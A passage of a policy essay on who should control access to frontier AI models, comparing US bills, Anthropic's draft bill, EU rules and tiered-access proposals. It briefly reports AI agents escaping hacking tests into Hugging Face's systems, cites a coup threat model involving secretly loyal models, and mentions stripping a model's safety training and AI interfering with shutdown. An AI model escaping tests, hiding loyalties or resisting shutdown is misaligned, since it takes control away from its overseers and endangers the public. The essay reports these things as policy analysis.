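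Just Security argues that the leading developers may like this arrangement. The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. A large company confident of its access to officials could gain more from their discretion than from a law that treats everyone alike. This is plausible, but OpenAI publicly objected to its own limited release, so even a leading developer doesn't always benefit.

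Just Security warns that making the process mandatory would lock in the large firms' advantage, but that depends on the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, the heaviest duties would fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that this would spare startups. The bill would do less for small companies seeking early access to a model, because it has no rules for choosing early-access partners.

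### Seizure of power

The most serious fear is that a small group could use superior AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other staff, who might refuse. If AI can do their jobs, plotters would no longer need their help.

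Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at a developer might train a secret loyalty into a model that the military later uses. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Early access matters most for this last danger. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, so the report's argument is about the future. One of its premises is already true: staff at AI companies use models that nobody else has. But the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 after Mythos Preview suggests that their lead has been too short and too narrow for a takeover. The danger would grow if a developer used AI to speed up its own research and moved far ahead of its rivals.

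Forethought recommends that developers and governments adopt rules against using AI for coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest AI abilities among several independent parties. Sharing would make it harder for one group to dominate, but each extra holder is another target for thieves.

### The victims of wide access

People who want to restrict dangerous abilities reply that open access also harms people. A patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers gains nothing from everyone having had the same tools. The Firefox experiment showed how much damage an attacker could do with a freely downloadable model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200.

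This reply is convincing for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, but it doesn't justify secrecy about who has access to them. A government can let more people examine and overrule access decisions without letting more people use the model. For example, an auditor can check whether officials treated two banks alike without using the model.

### Who should decide

Supporters of letting developers decide who gets access say that a developer knows its model best and can cut off a dangerous customer within hours. The White House officially takes roughly this position. But developers have asked for more government involvement. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." OpenAI had just published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines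 provision by provision. On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026).

The argument for letting the executive branch decide is that its agencies know about secret threats and can act quickly. Someone has to be able to act at night or on a weekend, when Congress can't. Under the White House order, officials help choose partners to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. But a president may also have political or personal reasons to help one company over another.

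Those who prefer a legislature and courts accept that officials may sometimes have to act first. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress cancel the decision. Relying on Congress and the courts suits lasting rules better than urgent ones, and Congress first has to agree on a law.

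Others want an independent body. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to a football referee, because players don't call their own fouls. They would eventually give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that national regulators might one day authorise releases after independent tests, with an international agency monitoring the national regulatory systems. The difficulty is finding people who understand frontier models but don't depend on developers or governments for money and access.

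The remaining position is to have as few gatekeepers as possible. Its supporters favour open weights because people can then run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, check them independently and rely less on a few companies. Toh and Jain, who oppose open weights at the frontier, list Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among the supporters. They note that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights. Open weights remove the risk of favouritism, since nobody needs permission, but they make it impossible to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

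No single body is both fast and fair enough to handle access decisions by itself. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets officials act first and defend their decision later, so how long they can act alone matters a great deal.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the most detailed bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support their earlier draft.

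The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety work at least every six months. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law.

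Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, and would need a written finding for a final one. The table compares these rules with the real June 12 letter and with the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill.

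| | June 12 letter | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | A ground under export law | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a serious incident has already happened |
| Warning to the developer | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | None required |
| First review | No deadline | 14 days for a request to lift the order; 30 days for a hearing decision | Five days for a petition; silence counts as refusal |
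| Court review | Narrow grounds | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | The developer has 60 days to file |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None |

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, it would have given Anthropic better reasons for the order but might not have restored access sooner. Even if the company had requested a hearing on the first day, Commerce could have taken 30 days to decide, and the actual controls lasted only 18. Anthropic would have received an answer to a request to lift the order by June 26, but from the Secretary who issued it. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

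The bill would have had more effect on what Commerce had to prove. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could find the same flaws that Fable could, Commerce would have struggled to justify a final order.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out the export-control letter if the letter was really based on such a risk. Officials could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as preventing rivals from copying the model. OpenAI could have argued that the rule also covered the request to limit GPT-5.6, but it would have had to sue the officials whose cooperation it wanted.

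Some provisions could make selective access easier. An order may apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so Commerce could lawfully confine a model to chosen users. A developer could delay its public safety report on a model it released confidentially for security reasons, if it sent the report to Commerce. A programme like Glasswing might qualify for this delay. Only the developer would have a right to a hearing, so a customer that lost access, or never got it, would gain no right to appeal.

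The bill might also miss some of the strongest models, since some of Anthropic's frontier models fall below its threshold. If Fable 5 was one of them, none of these protections would have applied to it in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power for officials to raise the threshold, but none to lower it. Anthropic's June proposal set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's.

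### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill written by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a supporter points out that no law now guarantees that they can.

The bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to use these controls. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the Trump administration would decide when to use this power. It says the power covers any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower and requires that an incident has already occurred. Qualifying incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that kills at least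 ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

Researchers bypassing Fable's safeguards wouldn't count as such an incident, so this bill would not have authorised the June 12 letter. It wouldn't have prevented the letter either, since it doesn't change the Commerce Department's export powers. It also doesn't cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI.

The bill may not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI's agents were in training runs and hacking tests when they escaped. The government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once an agent reaches another company's systems, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

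The Kill Switch Act would probably cover slightly smaller models than the FRONTIER Act. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the FRONTIER Act's line. As chips become cheaper, the same sum will buy more operations, so the Kill Switch Act's threshold, measured in operations, will rise without an amendment.

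### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

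*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to prove a model's risk to a court before blocking it. If such a law had also replaced the Commerce Department's export powers, officials would have had to convince a judge before shutting off Fable 5, and they would probably have failed with the evidence now public. OpenAI could also have refused to limit GPT-5.6 with less fear of a similar letter.

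The draft would thus have protected developers better in June than either House bill, but officials might lose time if a model was dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop such a model than it is today. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the change because it had just lost its newest products because of a government letter.

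Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is prepared to accept. Anthropic admitted that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

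### State laws and the European Union

State AI safety laws would have changed little in June. They mainly govern what developers disclose rather than who may use a model, and no state can cancel a federal export order. They can still help create a record, as California's SB 53 does through its quarterly summaries.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the new law. Developers would still have to summarise the risks of internal use every three months, but would send the summary to the Commerce Department. States that thought the federal rules too weak couldn't demand more information.

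The EU's powers have been in force since August. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give reasons when it asks for access to a model, developers have a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can review fines. For developers, these rules would do well on the five tests. They offer much less to a European company that an American developer refuses to supply, because the Commission can restrict a model in Europe but has no general power to make anyone supply one. Even if the powers had applied in June, they wouldn't have brought back Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

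### A record of each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a step that a developer could take without a new law. Before each important decision, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that named the person responsible but protected the objectors.

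The paper also calls for regulators to answer for their decisions. A Commerce Department record from June would have shown who assessed the Amazon report and whether anyone argued for a narrower order. The supervisor could have checked Kessler's statement that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". For GPT-5.6, a record would have shown whether officials approved customers one by one or merely received OpenAI's list. It wouldn't have restored anyone's access, and the paper concedes that naming the person responsible serves no purpose if the record can't change anything.

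They also warn against judging people only by results, because a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Access decisions have the same problem. An official who approves a company that later misuses a model will get the blame, but nobody may notice when a refused hospital suffers an attack the model could have prevented. A useful record would have to include refusals, or officials would have good reason to be too cautious.

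### Access in tiers

Toh and Jain would let regulators or an independent body decide which models are suitable for which users. Anyone could download simple models for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger ones, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful ones, through a service that identifies users, logs what they do and can cut them off.

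The body would judge each model by its abilities, how independently it can act, the field it is for, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest result would decide the model's tier. A weak model for running a power station could therefore face tighter rules than a stronger one for writing essays.

If this system had been in place in June, it would probably have put Fable 5 in the top tier from the start. The public would never have had access to it, so there would have been no sudden shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol might have stayed with its first customers for much longer than two weeks, though Luna, the cheapest version, might have gone to a lower tier. The proposal would make restrictions more predictable, but it would restrict the strongest models far more than the government did. It would also give its independent body a great deal of power, which would make the five tests even more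 important.

### The bills after the midterm elections

No federal bill on access to frontier models appears to have become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on the same day, and it does not appear to have come to a vote. Nobody appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

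Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, Stan reported in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month the negotiations had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

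Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed expire with the current Congress on January 3, so the sponsors of both House bills would have to reintroduce them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though Trump would still have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

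Senators from both parties may have come close to proposing a new bill on advanced AI since then. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were nearly ready to propose one, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The report is undated and relies on unnamed sources.

Newsquawk also reported that the administration's AI task force had agreed to set an end-of-month deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The audits could give officials better evidence about new models before Congress acts, but applicants wouldn't learn from them why they were left off the trusted-partner list.
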